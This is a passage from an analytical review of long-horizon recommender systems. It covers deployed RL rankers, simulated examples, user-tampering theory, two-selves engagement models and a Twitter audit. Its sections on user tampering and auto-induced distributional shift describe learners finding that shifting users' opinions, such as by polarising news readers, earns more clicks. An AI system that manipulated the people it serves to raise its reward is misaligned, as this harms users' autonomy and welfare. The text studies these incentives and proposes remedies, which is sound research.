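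*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), one of two approaches Pinterest has tried, trained a policy on simulated users, a method Chen and colleagues had ruled out as unrealistic in 2019. The simulator was an ordinary response-prediction model trained on 700 million video sessions from more than 80 million users. The reward for each video was the predicted probability that the user would save it, summed over the session with a discount factor of γ = 0.75. The paper refers to "user satisfaction", but the researchers did not ask users whether they were satisfied.

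Wang and colleagues kept Pinterest's supervised ranker and gave it additional things to predict, which they call downstream rewards. To choose them, they looked for behaviour that preceded a change from at most one active day a week to three or more. Saves and deep exploration of related images predicted the change. Light browsing across many topics looked promising too, until they adjusted for how much each person had seen, after which the association turned negative. These are correlations, and the model that ranked the candidates was only moderately accurate. The team then built three rewards from the user's later activity that day:

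- later saves, downloads and screenshots in the same session, with earlier ones counting more;
- a penalty for opening an image and leaving it almost at once, with no useful action afterwards;
- a reward for engaging with an item unlike any of the user's established interests.

| System | Compared with | Change in live test |
|---|---|---|
| SlateQ | Same ranker, immediate engagement | More engagement time, shown only in a graph |
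| Kuaishou return time | Automated search for ranking weights | App opens +0.450%, daily users +0.2%, next-day retention +0.053% |
| RecoMind | Ranking by the next predicted save | Videos watched +8.85%, watched 10 seconds or more +15.81%, saves +3.69% |
| Pinterest, deeper sessions | Ranking by immediate actions | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.36%, total time +0.10% |
| Pinterest, quick-exit penalty | Ranking by immediate actions | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.16%, total time +0.35% |
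| Pinterest, new interests | Ranking by immediate actions | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.1%, total time +0.15% |

Meta reported a similar result for a recommender that allocates slots by auction in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers learned to estimate how much engagement follows a recommendation and biased the auction towards items with higher estimates. This improved long-term engagement in a live test.

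Together, these results are decent evidence that a longer horizon raises engagement, but the size of the gain depends a lot on the baseline. RecoMind's baseline ranked by predicted saves alone, and a ranker that combined several predictions might have been harder to beat. Although RecoMind's reward was saves, saves rose much less than viewing did, so users saved about 5% fewer of the videos they watched.

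Wang and colleagues first applied the quick-exit penalty with a one-second threshold for all users, and the overall figures for the home feed improved. Longer measurement then showed engagement and retention trending down among less active users. The team cut the threshold to half a second for those users, and the trends turned positive. A reward can therefore improve engagement in a short test and still reduce later engagement for some users, apart from the question of how much they value that engagement.

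### How changing the user can pay

All of these systems count reward that arrives after the user has seen their recommendations. If those recommendations change what the user likes, the later reward includes the effects of that change.

Suppose the site recommends one video at noon and one in the evening to the woman with the broken brake. She clicks a repair video with probability 0.5 and a crash compilation with probability 0.4, but if she sees a compilation at noon, she clicks another that evening with probability 0.9. A click predictor shows repair videos both times, for an expected 1.0 clicks. A policy trained on total clicks shows two compilations, for 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 expected clicks. The policy can learn this without a concept of taste, because in a log with enough noon compilations, more evening clicks follow them.

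*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for the general phenomenon, in which a learning system's own behaviour changes its inputs. A recommender's inputs are people. The system can change what a given person likes, or it can change who uses the site, for example by showing inflammatory material that attracts some people and drives others away. Either change can make the audience easier to predict and serve.

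Such a shift isn't always bad. Ie and colleagues deliberately built one into the simulator they used to test SlateQ, so that the learner could nudge people towards better topics. Of the simulator's 20 topics, 14 have low average quality. Reading a document changes the user's interest in its topic, usually by strengthening an existing interest, and better documents make the session last longer. Compared with a short-horizon ranker, the best SlateQ policy raised the average return from 166.3 to 174.6 and the average quality of what users read from −0.54 to −0.31. This was good for the simulated users because quality alone determined their satisfaction, and satisfaction prolonged their sessions. If crash compilations had prolonged sessions instead, the same algorithm would have been rewarded for nudging people towards them.

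Pinterest has deployed a reward for new interests with the same aim. The company wants people to find more uses for the site, so it doubles the training weight of examples in which they do. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%. Many users would presumably welcome wider interests, but Pinterest is still rewarding its recommender for changing their behaviour.

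### The path through the user's opinions

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses causal diagrams to show the incentive. In the simplest one, a recommendation Aₜ affects the recorded state Sₜ₊₁, and the reward depends on that state.

They argue that this leaves something out. Alice and Bob, two students, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob's friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable, θₜ, for the opinions and interests that the record does not capture. Recommendations can affect θ as well, which creates a second route to reward:

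- Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → reward
- Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → reward

Designers intend the upper path, in which the system recommends something and the user responds well. The lower path runs through a change in the user. Researchers who use these diagrams say that a learner has an instrumental control incentive over any variable on a path from its decision to its reward. The diagram shows only that influence is possible. In the two-video example, if the noon compilation raised the evening probability to 0.5 instead of 0.9, showing compilations twice would earn 0.9 clicks, less than the 1.0 from repair videos. The learner would then have no reason to show compilations twice.

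Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering as a recommender influencing people's opinions as a means to more engagement, and they distinguish tampering that is learnable from tampering that a system exploits. Tampering is *learnable* if changing θ can increase the system's expected reward. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, its policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on preferences. A system may never exploit learnable tampering, because it lacks data or because other strategies earn more reward.

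The definition of exploitation is precise but hard to apply. Nobody can train YouTube's recommender in a world where videos don't affect anyone, so outside a simulator the comparison has to rely on a model. The definition can also include policies that do no harm, such as introducing a beginner to easy bicycle repairs because she will later enjoy harder ones, or avoiding upsetting videos because they put people off the site. Finding exploitation would show that a system uses its influence on people, but deciding whether they are worse off would take a separate judgement.

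### A simulated news recommender

To see whether a standard algorithm would find the lower path, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small news recommender. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, every time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. Five types of user start with these click probabilities:

| User | Left source | Centrist source | Right source |
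|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulator multiplies her probability of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the probability cannot exceed 0.75. Left-wing articles have the same effect on a right-wing user's probability of clicking right-wing articles. Centrists do not change. The recommender's only inputs are how many articles from each source it has shown the user and how many of those the user has clicked.

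The learner used Q-learning, which estimates the total later reward from each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the version without a deep network because it provably converges on the best policy. They then ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user.

The policy showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the episode, which revealed their political leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists mainly centrist articles. The same pattern appeared with four types of user that were not in the training population.

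With a longer horizon, a recommender can gain clicks overall from smaller changes in the user. For a strong-left user, replacing one left-wing article with a right-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. If 29 recommendations remain afterwards, all left-wing, the system recovers the loss once the opposing article raises her click probability by about 2.6%. With four remaining, the increase would have to be 19%, and with one remaining, 75%. A system that looks hundreds of recommendations ahead could in principle gain from effects far too small for the user to notice, although it would need a great deal of data to detect them.

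Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a simple alternative that recommends at random for ten articles and then keeps recommending from whichever source has done best. The two earned similar rewards. This worries them because the learner kept converging on the polarising strategy even though another did about as well. But the simple policy shows a partisan user three or four opposing articles during its random phase, so it too hardens her views, though by accident. A fairer comparison would be with the best policy that never shows opposing articles. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the learner's reward came from tampering.

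### How much depends on the simulated response

The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use a strategy of changing users' opinions to get more clicks, without anyone programming it in. It doesn't show that real users respond this way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the response into the simulator. They cite research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, and they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. For the strategy to work, opposing articles must make people click more often on articles from their own side, by enough to make up for the lost clicks, and the effect must last. Polarisation doesn't guarantee this, since someone could become more hostile to the other party without reading more news.

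The simulator's rule for how users respond to articles also makes the long-horizon learner look unusually different from a short-horizon one. Only opposing articles harden users' views, so a click predictor that knew a user was left-wing would show her left-wing articles from the start, and her opinions would never change. If reading left-wing articles instead made people more left-wing, much as SlateQ's simulated readers usually become more interested in what they read, the click predictor would move her further left with every article, and a long-horizon learner might behave similarly.

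Short-horizon systems can also shift users' tastes. A click predictor that shows crash compilations to someone with a slight interest in them may leave her with a strong one, and the next round of training will take the strong interest as given. But the predictor has no incentive to accept fewer clicks now in order to change her. Whether a system has that incentive matters for predicting what a more capable learner would do, but it may not matter much to the user, because a large accidental shift could harm her more than a small one the system was rewarded for causing.

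### Does a window of a few hours remove the incentive?

The 4-to-10-hour reward window and the one-step importance weight in YouTube's 2019 method both weaken the incentive to change the user, but neither removes it.

A change in the user adds to the reward only if it leads to clicks within the window. If the two videos in the example are eight hours apart, a 4-hour window leaves out the evening click. The noon choice is then between 0.5 for the repair video and 0.4 for the compilation, so the system picks the repair video. A 10-hour window includes the evening click, so the shift can increase the total reward.

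Although the window limits the reward for each nudge, it does not limit how much repeated nudges can change a person. Suppose each crash compilation makes a user more interested in crashes for the rest of the afternoon, and a little of that interest lasts. The afternoon clicks reward the policy for showing compilations every day. The lasting interest builds up over months, even though it is never counted in the reward.

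The one-step correction has a subtler effect, because the later rewards it credits to a choice still depend on what the old policy β recommended next. Let q be the probability that β shows a compilation in the evening, whatever she saw at noon. The expected returns that the learner sees are

- repair video at noon: 0.5 + 0.4q + 0.5(1 − q) = 1.0 − 0.1q
- compilation at noon: 0.4 + 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.9 + 0.4q.

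The compilation wins when q is above 0.2. Below that, the old system exploited the new taste too rarely for the noon compilation to get any credit for creating it. The one-step correction therefore blocks strategies that the old policies did not already complete by chance.

Retraining weakens this protection. Suppose q is 0.1. In the first round, the repair video has the higher return at noon, 0.99 to 0.94. But some people in the log saw a compilation at noon, and for them a compilation is also the better choice in the evening, by 0.9 to 0.5, so the policy learns to show it. Once the company deploys that policy and logs its choices, people who see a compilation at noon get another in the evening. The returns in the second round are 1.3 for the compilation and 1.0 for the repair video, so the policy starts showing compilations at noon. No step in this process looks more than one choice ahead.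 Ie and colleagues describe repeated training and serving in SlateQ as a form of policy iteration, the standard procedure for building a long-term plan from such one-step improvements.

At YouTube, this would have happened more slowly because a large share of the logs came from other recommenders and because training did not correct for how often the new policy brings users into each state. Without that correction, training concentrates on the kinds of users that the old policies produced, so the system is slower to learn how to serve people whose tastes the new policy has changed.

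The newer systems differ in the same respects. Kuaishou's retention policy has by far the longer effective horizon, about 20 sessions, but it can adjust only eight ranking weights. It could learn that a certain mix of videos brings a user back sooner, but it can't directly choose a video for its effect on her opinions. RecoMind can choose individual items, but its horizon is only a few videos, and its simulated users' long-term interests stay fixed during a session. It can exploit changes in mood or momentum that the response model has learned from logs, but not slower changes.

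### What deployed systems can tell us

Evidence of tampering on a real platform would have to show that recommendations change what people like, that some of the resulting tastes yield more reward than others, and that the trained policy favours the higher-reward tastes because of that later reward. The live tests of SlateQ, Kuaishou's retention policy, RecoMind and Pinterest's downstream rewards were not designed to distinguish these conditions. They measured what people did while the new policy was choosing their recommendations, and people whose tastes haven't changed may still click on different things because the site shows them different things.

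Ben Ayed and colleagues found no change in measures of diversity, which is weak evidence that RecoMind did not push people into narrower viewing. At Kuaishou, the advantage in app opens grew for about 100 days, with a sharp rise after day 80, and then levelled off. This could mean that users' habits were slowly changing, but Cai and colleagues attribute it to continued training of the policy, and their data fit either explanation.

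A platform could test fairly easily whether a long-horizon policy changes its users. After a long trial, it would give both groups the same recommender for a few weeks. If the people who had used the long-horizon policy still chose different videos than the other group from the same kind of page, the policy had changed them. This would not prove that the policy chose its recommendations because they would change users. Asking the users would help to show whether they minded the change.

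### Shorter horizons and hidden paths

The obvious remedy is to go back to a short horizon, since a learner with γ = 0 gets no credit for changing the user's later tastes. This gives up the engagement gained from looking ahead and any benefit to users that came with it, as when a touring film that starts slowly leads to a new hobby. The learner can also still shift users' tastes by accident.

Krueger and colleagues found that training a learner only on immediate reward does not reliably prevent it from sacrificing reward now to make its task easier later. They tested such learners in tiny environments where this trade was possible. With ordinary training, the learners mostly did not make it. Many did when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner was still trained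 on immediate reward, but selection favoured those whose past behaviour had made their present task easier. In a simulated news site, adding population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

Companies run a slower version of this loop by hand. When engineers compare click predictors in trials that last several weeks and keep the one with the best retention, they select for anything that raised retention, including changes in the users. A model trained to predict only the next click can therefore be selected for its effects over a month. Pinterest's team likewise tuned the ranking weights of its downstream rewards to improve retention measures while holding immediate engagement steady.

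Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none stays in one copy long enough to benefit from changing it. This worked in the tiny environments but not in the news simulation. On a real site, it would mean rotating users among policies, which would make it harder for any policy to learn about return visits.

Another approach keeps the long horizon but doesn't credit the learner with reward gained by changing the user's tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. Their method scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default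 action. With a repair video as the default, the noon compilation would score at most 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, because the calculation uses her unchanged evening tastes. The repair video still scores 1.0, so the learner gains nothing by shifting her tastes.

This removes the incentive without requiring anyone to decide which tastes people ought to have. It also doesn't give the system an incentive to keep people as they are, which would be a problem when somebody changes her mind for good reasons. But the designer must estimate what each user's tastes would have been after a recommendation she never got, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. The estimate has to come from a causal model of the user, and an error in that model could leave part of the incentive in place. The learner may also still change people as a side effect of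 pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which is a strong assumption for a recommender that someone uses for hours every day.

A simpler way to remove the incentive is to model the user's tastes once and reward the system for the engagement that this model predicts, regardless of what she does later. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the model goes out of date. If she becomes interested in politics on her own, the system will keep showing her very little of it. Updating the model from her clicks would solve that but restore the incentive, because her clicks also reflect the recommender's effect on her tastes. Separating that effect from changes that would have happened anyway requires a forecast of how her tastes would have developed without the recommender. Micah Carroll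 and colleagues have tried to learn such a forecast from data, so that training can penalise the difference between it and the tastes she develops with the recommender.

Kasirzadeh and Evans instead suggest using a short-horizon model to represent the user and reinforcement learning to serve other parties, such as the people who make the videos. This removes the incentive to change users only if those parties gain nothing from such changes. A video maker's future income depends on how many people like that kind of video, so a long-horizon model rewarded for the maker's income would have much the same incentive to get more people to like it.

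## Why the same logs fit satisfied and dissatisfied users

The value gap can appear even if a recommender never changes anyone's tastes. Suppose the woman with the broken brake likes the same videos in June as in January, but her visits have doubled in length. The site may have become more useful to her or harder to leave, and the log can look the same in either case.

Companies usually treat longer visits as good news because they assume that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. The platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, but it can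 still fail because it sees only their behaviour.

### Two selves in one session

The model gives each user an impulsive self, "system 1", and a reflective self, "system 2". Four numbers describe a visit:

- p is the probability, after each item, that the impulsive self wants another. If it does, the user watches the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.
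- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. Once that interest ends, further items are worth nothing to her.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while her interest lasts.
- W is what the same time would have been worth elsewhere, for example asleep.

A visit then has two phases. Interest ends after each item with probability 1 − q, so the first phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. After that she would like to leave, but she can do so only when the impulse lets go, which happens with probability 1 − p at each step. It may let go immediately, so the second phase averages p/(1 − p) items, and each costs her W. Adding the phases gives

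expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the site, and the model assumes that she knows what a visit is worth to her on average. If the first formula is negative, she stays away, and both utility and session length are zero.

### Three ways to double a session

Let W = 1 and start with content that has no pull on the impulsive self.

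| Content | v | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Padded out | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

All three changes double the average session length. In the third row, her interest still runs out after five items, and the five she watches afterwards cancel everything she gained. A utility of zero means the visit was no better than what she would otherwise have done, so if p rises any further, she stops visiting. The company would see sessions get longer and then see its users leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero.

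The last row can be explained without impulse. The site has split a good tutorial into many short parts, so it takes her longer to get what she came for. According to another of their theorems, whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than some other available content, it has either a higher p than that content or both a higher q and a lower v.

Quitting protects her only if she can judge what a visit is worth. Suppose p is 0.9 but she thinks it is 0.8. She expects a utility of 5 − 4 = 1 and gets 5 − 9 = −4, so she keeps coming back even though each visit makes her worse off. Videos embedded in other sites also reach her without her deciding to visit. Rewarding a policy for engagement over months would favor keeping p below the point where she quits, since a user who has left produces no more engagement, but it would not favor lowering p further.

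### When engagement is a good guide

More gripping content is often more enjoyable too. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, with v = 2 + p, q = 0.8 and W = 1. As p rises from 0 to about 0.55, average session length grows from 5 to 6.2 items and utility grows from 5 to 6.5. Beyond that point, sessions keep growing but utility falls, reaching zero at p ≈ 0.9, where the average session is 14.5 items long. A company that followed engagement would therefore raise utility at first, but it could not tell from its session data when utility began to fall.

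Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v always lies within 0.05 of 2, and sessions with the best content average five items, then maximising session length lowers the user's utility by at most about 0.6, from roughly 5. A library of lectures might meet these conditions, but a general video site probably doesn't, because its content ranges from repair tutorials to crash compilations.

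### Why a bigger log doesn't help

A company can see the full spread of session lengths as well as the average. In the table, session lengths have a standard deviation of 9.5 items in the second row and 7.1 in the third, so a company that trusted the model completely could tell these two rows apart by this difference in spread.

That doesn't work in general. A session's length is the sum of its two phases, and swapping p and q only swaps the phases. A user with q = 5/6 and p = 0.8 therefore has the same distribution of session lengths as the user in the third row, whose q is 0.8 and p is 5/6. But her utility is 6 − 4 = 2, compared with the third-row user's 0. The value v doesn't affect session length, provided she visits.

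Statisticians call this an identification problem. Two different situations produce the same data, so no amount of it can show which one is real. Importance weights and exploration don't help, because a recommendation that adds five items by raising q earns the same reward as one that adds five by raising p.

Live experiments have the same limitation if the outcome is engagement. Suppose a company tests how many thumbnails to show beside a video. More thumbnails give the user's reflective self a better choice, but each one may also tempt her impulsive self. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, a page of ten will tempt her 65% of the time. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the number of thumbnails that maximises session length tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, although they also construct a case where it is lower.

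Real logs also contain likes, shares and skips, which may be better evidence than minutes of what users value, but the company can't check that using the same log.

Lerman suspects that the problem is worse than ambiguity, because a model trained to predict behaviour learns impulsive reactions more easily than considered judgements. Impulsive reactions are faster, more frequent and more alike from person to person. If so, training would find content that raises p sooner than it finds content that raises q. The argument comes from psychology and is worth testing directly on a recommender's data.

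### Data that would separate the cases

The simplest addition is a survey after the session. For both of the users with identical session lengths, a session of one item is worth 1. A session of 20 items is worth 3.7 on average to the user with the higher q and −1.7 to the user with the higher p. Survey scores would therefore rise with session length for the first user and fall for the second. Even if a platform collected far too few answers to train on, it might still learn from them which kind of content it has.

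It could also ask people how long they had meant to stay, which estimates the first phase directly. In the table, their answers would average 10 items for the interesting content and 5 for the moreish content. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising unwanted time alone, because unwanted time is also zero when people never visit.

Counting visitors also helps, because people have different alternatives to visiting. At the starting point in the table, anyone with W below 2 gains from visiting. Raising q to 0.9 keeps all of these users. Raising p to 5/6 drives away those with W above 1, and the rest have sessions twice as long. A dashboard that averages only over active users would show session length doubling in both cases.

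Changes to the interface offer another test. A suggested break interrupts the impulse and gives the reflective self a chance to leave. If many people leave then, they had probably already lost interest. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences depend on the designer being right about how a break or autoplay affects p.

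### Inferring value from return visits

Deciding to come back tomorrow is usually more deliberate than deciding to watch one more clip. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use this difference to infer what users value from behaviour alone. They object that the two-selves model makes visiting all or nothing, whereas people visit more or less often depending on how past visits went.

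They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. The rate at which a user arrives at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [ a₁b₁e^(−b₁(t−t′)) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂(t−t′)) ],

where the sum runs over her earlier visits t′ and μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway. The first term in the brackets is the effect of impulse and the second is the effect of value. The number a₁ is how many further visits a session sets off through impulse, on average, and a₂ is how many it sets off through value. The rates b₁ and b₂ control how fast each effect fades, and the crucial assumption is that b₁ is larger, so that impulse fades sooner.

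Most of the simulations use b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1. If time is in days, the impulse effect falls to 2% of its initial strength after one day, and the value effect falls to 37%. A crash compilation might bring the woman back later the same evening, while a good repair video makes her more likely to return over the next few days.

Both a₁ and a₂ depend on what she watched. The model describes each video by a known list of features and each user by two unknown lists, one for impulse and one for value. The better a session matches one of her lists, the larger the corresponding effect. After estimating both lists from the timing of her visits, the system can rank videos only by how well they match her value list.

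Agarwal and colleagues prove that the timing of visits is enough to recover both lists, given unlimited data and several conditions. The two fading rates must differ, the videos must be varied enough to reveal all her tastes, and what the site shows her must not depend on when she visited before. The last condition is hard to meet for a system like YouTube's, which uses her history to model her.

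The tests used only data simulated from the same model. On that data, the method recovered the lists, and ranking by the estimated value list gave the highest possible utility. Ranking by the two lists combined, which stood in for engagement, gave little more than half that utility once impulse and value were slightly opposed. When impulse and value faded at the same rate, the method could not separate them.

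It also needs a lot of data. The test that varied the fading rates used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A real person who visits three times a day would take over 900 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling people who behave similarly, which helps if they also value similar things.

### Habit, and people who have had enough

The theorem separates a fast effect from a slow one. Treating the slow effect as value is an assumption, and habit is slow too. If the woman gets used to opening the app in bed, the method would attribute lasting value to the videos that formed the habit.

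Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive use. They defend their method with evidence that utility and long-term retention are correlated. Even if the model is only roughly right, they expect return visits to be a better guide to utility than engagement is, on average. That seems reasonable for a whole population, but less so for the heaviest users, who probably return more out of habit. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave habit to future work. They distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes how much a person enjoys later use and how she feels without it.

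Low use can also be mistaken for dissatisfaction, because people can stay away from something they value. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user who visits more often when recommendations are good but whose interest declines with heavy use. A week with few visits may mean that she has had enough for now, or that she has no reason to come back and enough self-control to stay away.

Kuaishou's retention policy rewards quick returns, which is also different from using returns as evidence of value. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, impulse matters most in the first hours after a visit, so rewarding quick returns favours the effect they try to remove. They warn that a platform could increase its daily users by making sessions that leave people wanting so much more that they keep coming back on impulse alone.

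### Temptation and the alternatives to watching

To choose a recommendation, a system needs to predict whether the user will watch it, as well as how much she would value it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an "enrichment", its inherent value to the user, and a "temptation", its immediate appeal. In their model, the user chooses among the recommended items and one outside option, picking the one with the highest weighted average of enrichment and temptation. When she rates an item afterwards, she puts more weight on enrichment than she did when choosing.

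In this made-up example enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, which are typical values in their simulations.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touring film | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Lively repair documentary | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Crash compilation | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Outside: scrolling another app | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | – |
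| Outside: going to bed | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | – |

Suppose her alternative is scrolling another app. If the site recommends the touring film, she ignores it and scrolls, which gives her an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the documentary, she watches it and gets 6. If it recommends the crash compilation alongside the documentary, she watches the compilation instead and gets 2, so an extra recommendation can do harm even though she is free to ignore it. If her alternative is going to bed, the documentary would keep her up and leave her worse off by 3. The best recommendation is then the touring film, because she would ignore it and go to bed.

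The first DVD that one of the three researchers got from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours. The researcher returned it unwatched four months later and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full information, the best strategy is to recommend in each round the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what the user gets if she turns it down. To estimate enrichment and temptation, they combine choices with ratings. In the table, users choose the compilation more often but rate it lower, and that difference reveals temptation. The platform must also know the average enrichment of whatever people do instead, which would take a survey.

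In simulations with 1,000 users, this strategy did better than recommending by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone or by temptation alone. It also did better in a test built on MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered, so the researchers had to construct that data, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The test therefore shows that the strategy works if the model is right, but it is weaker evidence about whether real viewers behave this way.

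The outside option matters in other settings too. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated people choosing places to go in their free time. An ordinary recommender left 39.7% of them worse off than their own choice would have. That fell to about 31% when the system recommended a place only if it seemed likely enough to be worth the trip. Even a recommender with full information about everyone's preferences left 27.8% worse off, because it didn't account for congestion or for where people would otherwise have gone.

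### What a user can do about it

A user who understands this could try to train the recommender by refusing to click on items that would keep her engaged for too long. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes how hard this is. In its model, the user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, her impulsive self decides how long to spend on it, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will bring the most engagement.

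Suppose a crash compilation holds her for 30 minutes and a repair video for 10. If she always accepts repair videos, the algorithm gets more watch time from them only when she accepts compilations less than a third of the time. Each time she refuses one, she gives up a little enjoyment now, and only later recommendations improve. Shirali proves that a user can align the algorithm with her interests if she plans further ahead than a critical horizon. Otherwise, she ends up serving the algorithm's objective. Other users make this harder, because the algorithm starts from what keeps users in general watching and must first learn that she is different.

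A small button that only requires an extra click can shorten the critical horizon considerably. It lets a user show strong disinterest without giving up the item, and it adds some of the missing information to the log. Shirali assumes an algorithm that already knows how each type of user behaves and responds perfectly, so real users might find steering harder. In YouTube's 2019 method, for example, a refusal did not directly count against a video.

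### Which self is the user?

Kleinberg and colleagues say that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. A critic could reply that this builds the conclusion into the model. People often plan to watch a lecture, watch comedy instead and are glad they did. Plans can also reflect guilt or an idea of what one ought to enjoy.

The formula shows how much depends on this. It gives items in the second phase no value at all. Suppose the impulsive self's enjoyment is worth e per item and ought to count. Utility becomes

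(v − W)/(1 − q) + p(e − W)/(1 − p).

For the user in the third row of the first table, this value is 0 if e = 0, 2.5 if e = 0.5 and 5 if e = 1. If e is greater than W, making the content more moreish is good for her.

*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that the whole field has left this question open, and that researchers commonly justify recommenders by saying they satisfy people's preferences but have no coherent account of how preferences relate to choices or to welfare. Anwar and colleagues avoid taking sides by defining enrichment as whatever the user genuinely wants to optimise, which leaves open what that is.

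The reflective self can take the whole evening into account, including the sleep she lost, while the impulsive self responds to one clip at a time. That is a reason to give the reflective self's judgement more weight, but not to count the enjoyment of the moment as zero. The objection also doesn't justify relying on revealed preference, because session lengths reveal e no better than they reveal p. A company that wanted to count both selves would still have to ask people, and it might get different answers during the session and the next morning.

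## Evidence on how far engagement departs from what users value

Outside researchers can ask users what they want to see, though they can't see what a platform counts as success for each user. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each person with the tweets that person wanted to see.

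The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes, so it was a supervised system. Most of the feeds in the studies below are also supervised, as far as the companies have disclosed. YouTube is a partial exception, because the 2019 REINFORCE policy supplied some of its candidate videos. In none of these studies did researchers ask users whether a reinforcement learner or a click predictor served them better.

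### What Twitter's algorithm chose

Milli and colleagues pre-registered the audit, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Their participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

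The chronological tweets show what people see because of the accounts they follow. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in both timelines, so the difference between the two is better evidence of the algorithm's effect than the ranked timeline alone.

The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers varied among the chronological tweets. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random ranked tweet scores higher than a random chronological one about 57% of the time for an effect of 0.24 and 63% of the time for an effect of 0.47, compared with 50% if ranking made no difference.

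| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of own side | +0.08 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
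| Happiness felt by reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

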